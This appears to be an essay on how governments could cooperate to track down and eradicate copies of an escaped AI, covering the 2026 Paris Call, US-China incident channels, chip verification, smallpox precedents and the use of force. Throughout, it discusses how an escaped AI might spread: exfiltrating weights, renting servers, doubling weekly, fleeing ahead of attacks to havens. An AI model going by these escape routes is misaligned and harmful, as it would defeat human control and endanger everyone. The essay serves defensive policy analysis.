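On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which commits developers to building mechanisms that can shut down models "within their control" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). This commitment doesn't cover escaped copies, so it would help to prevent escapes but not to reverse them.

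The signatories also recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing timely information about "AI control incidents". They promise only to explore whether a joint mechanism for cooperation would help. The declaration does not cover searching for copies or what governments should do when a country refuses to remove them.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that six countries signed the declaration at first. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. The Dutch government lists nine countries, adding Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. The declaration remains open to new signatories (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, 2026), which probably explains the difference.

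The two absent countries have about 82% of the AI computing capacity installed since 2022. Of the five companies with the most capacity, only Microsoft signed. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, which matters for preventing escapes, but the Paris signatories could not sweep most of the world's chips for an escaped AI.

Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the United States and China announced that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold further talks in November, according to the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

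This is close to the back channel that the RAND participants wanted, and it includes the two governments that matter most. But the government receiving a message would still have to believe it. If an American model attacked Chinese networks, Washington would say that the model had escaped, and it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. To convince Beijing, it might have to hand over logs and technical details of the model, and perhaps let in Chinese investigators.

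At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a worldwide framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He had warned in September that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody could verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

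Participants at the Barbados summit also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, so that every country could have a basic level of computing power. The pools would give an escaped AI more places to run. But inspectors could check a few shared sites more easily than many small ones, and countries that benefited from a pool would have something to lose by refusing inspection.

### Checking one another's computers

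Any agreement to remove copies of an escaped AI needs a way to check that each side has done its part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with limits on AI, assuming that a well-resourced government might try to cheat.

One simple method is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. They could start at once if governments let them in. A more advanced method would check each chip's location remotely. The chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would limit how far it could be from that server. This wouldn't require visits, but it would only work if a hostile government couldn't tamper with the chips. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers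 could help with almost any kind of agreement.

Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and computing can be spread across many small sites that work together. They expect most of their proposed methods to need years of development. They also point out that fewer governments are crucial to an agreement when computing power is concentrated in few places.

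Most of these proposals are meant to stop large training runs, and they would work less well against an escaped AI. One of the more promising ideas is to limit the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that the groups can't train a large model together but each can still run one. An escaped copy might need only 16 chips, so it could run inside a single group.

The bandwidth limit would still make it harder for the AI to spread. If a group of chips could send out only one megabyte a second, to take a made-up figure, a terabyte of weights would take about eleven and a half days to leave. The AI would take longer to double, so defenders would have more time between sweeps. The limit works only at sites that have it, and a haven presumably wouldn't.

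Barnett and colleagues consider a plan for leaders who act only after AI has done serious harm. Governments would first deal with the emergency and then monitor AI chips worldwide. If dangerous models had already spread widely, or if running them took little hardware, the monitoring might have to include personal computers. Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking hardware will become harder the longer governments wait.

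Another proposed plan would stop the production of new AI chips everywhere. Rival governments could verify the halt fairly easily, because chip factories are large, expensive and few. But a haven with 3% of the world's chips would then keep roughly that share instead of falling behind.

### Whether a common enemy would unite rivals

The joint American and Soviet work on smallpox is the obvious precedent for expecting rivals to cooperate against a common danger. An escaped AI might threaten both the United States and China by damaging their banks and power grids, and neither could safely assume that it would attack only the other.

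Some evidence supports this view. Participants in all four runs of the RAND exercise thought cooperation with China vital once they knew they were facing a rogue AI. The incident channel shows that both governments see some shared risk. Two governments can also coordinate more easily than a hundred, and these two could act against most of the world's chips just by giving orders at home.

The smallpox campaign never had to deal with misattribution, since nobody thought an outbreak in Ethiopia was a Soviet attack. Early in an AI incident, rival countries may suspect each other, and the RAND participants' first instincts included military moves that would have made later cooperation much harder. Even after learning that the AI was acting alone, they worried that China or others would exploit the crisis and wanted ways to deter this.

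The smallpox campaign was also slow. Its main phase began nine years after the Soviet proposal of 1958, and the campaign still succeeded because the disease was not growing rapidly worldwide. An escaped AI that doubled every week would double more than 50 times in a year if it didn't run out of chips first. Cooperation that began only after an escape would probably come too late to keep the AI from spreading to most of the places it could reach.

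I think the most serious difference is that an AI is useful to whoever captures it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a rivalry that already includes accusations of AI theft. Suppose Chinese investigators found the weights of an escaped American model that was better than any Chinese one. If they deleted the file, China would give up something it might otherwise spend years trying to match. Keeping it on a computer with no outside connection would pose little immediate danger, and nobody abroad could tell they had kept it. The Americans would expect this and would have even less reason to delete their own copy.

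The United States and Russia similarly kept laboratory stocks of smallpox after eradication, even though the virus had little use except in research and as a weapon. WHO's members have argued for decades about when to destroy the stocks. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, virus from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected and killed a medical photographer. A captured model could likewise escape again.

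Governments may also refuse to admit inspectors to protect the military secrets, commercial secrets and their own best models held in their data centres. Smallpox teams examined people's skin, whereas a team looking for copies of an AI might need to examine everything on a computer.

These objections apply unequally to the three aims. The United States and China could each remove running copies from their own clouds without trusting the other, and each would benefit even if the other did nothing. Suppression requires somewhat more trust, because each would want to know about outbreaks on the other's territory and might want evidence that the other was dealing with them. Removing every copy would require each to believe that the other had kept no copies, even in places it would never let inspectors see. A common enemy might well be enough for the first two aims, but I doubt it would be enough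 for the third.

### Force against a hold-out

If a government refused to act against copies of the AI on its territory, other governments could cut the country's network links, sabotage the machines running the copies or bomb the building that housed them. In one plan that Barnett and colleagues describe, states would deter one another from developing destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage the projects.

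That threat is aimed at a government with a large project to lose. It would mean less to one that was sheltering a few servers for rent, and nothing to one that did not know the servers were there. Attackers would also struggle to find a target as small as two servers.

An attack would destroy only the copies at sites the attackers knew about, and it could scatter others, much as the Pakistani army's offensive in Waziristan spread polio to other districts. With a few hours' warning, the AI or a non-cooperating state could send copies abroad before the attack, and one surviving copy would be enough for the AI to spread again.

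Force is riskier against larger targets. Against China, it could lead to nuclear war, which might do more harm than the escaped copies. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* points out that nobody knows where other states' red lines on AI are, or how they would react to an attack on their AI infrastructure. It isn't clear whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets in a war. The paper suggests that states agree in advance on rules for attacking such infrastructure, though it says these would be imperfect.

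Force is therefore realistic mainly against weak states with few chips. But these are also the states that others could most easily pay, help or cut off from suppliers. An attack might also lead other governments to hide their copies or refuse inspectors, much as the CIA's vaccination scheme in Abbottabad led some Pakistani parents to refuse real vaccinators. An attack would make most sense where a few copies could do enormous harm, their location was certain and the government had already refused everything else.

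### Whether threats could work on the AI

Governments could instead try to deter the AI itself. According to the Los Alamos paper, deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. A capable AI could presumably perceive a threat, but it might not care about the punishment, since the destruction of one copy may matter little to a system with thousands of others.

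Threatening the AI also fails when the goal is eradication, because a threat works only if the target can avoid punishment by complying. If governments intend to delete every copy whatever the AI does, it gains nothing by behaving well. Governments that accepted suppression instead could offer to leave a few harmless copies alone, but the AI would have to believe them, and they would have to believe that the copies would stay harmless.

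Still, these doubts rest on guesses about how such an AI would think. Vermeer left deterrence and persuasion out of his comparison but considers them likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy. The RAND participants faced an AI that did not communicate at all, and they wanted to know more about its motives before deciding how to approach it. Governments can more reliably threaten the people who rent servers to the AI, since those people have money and freedom to lose.
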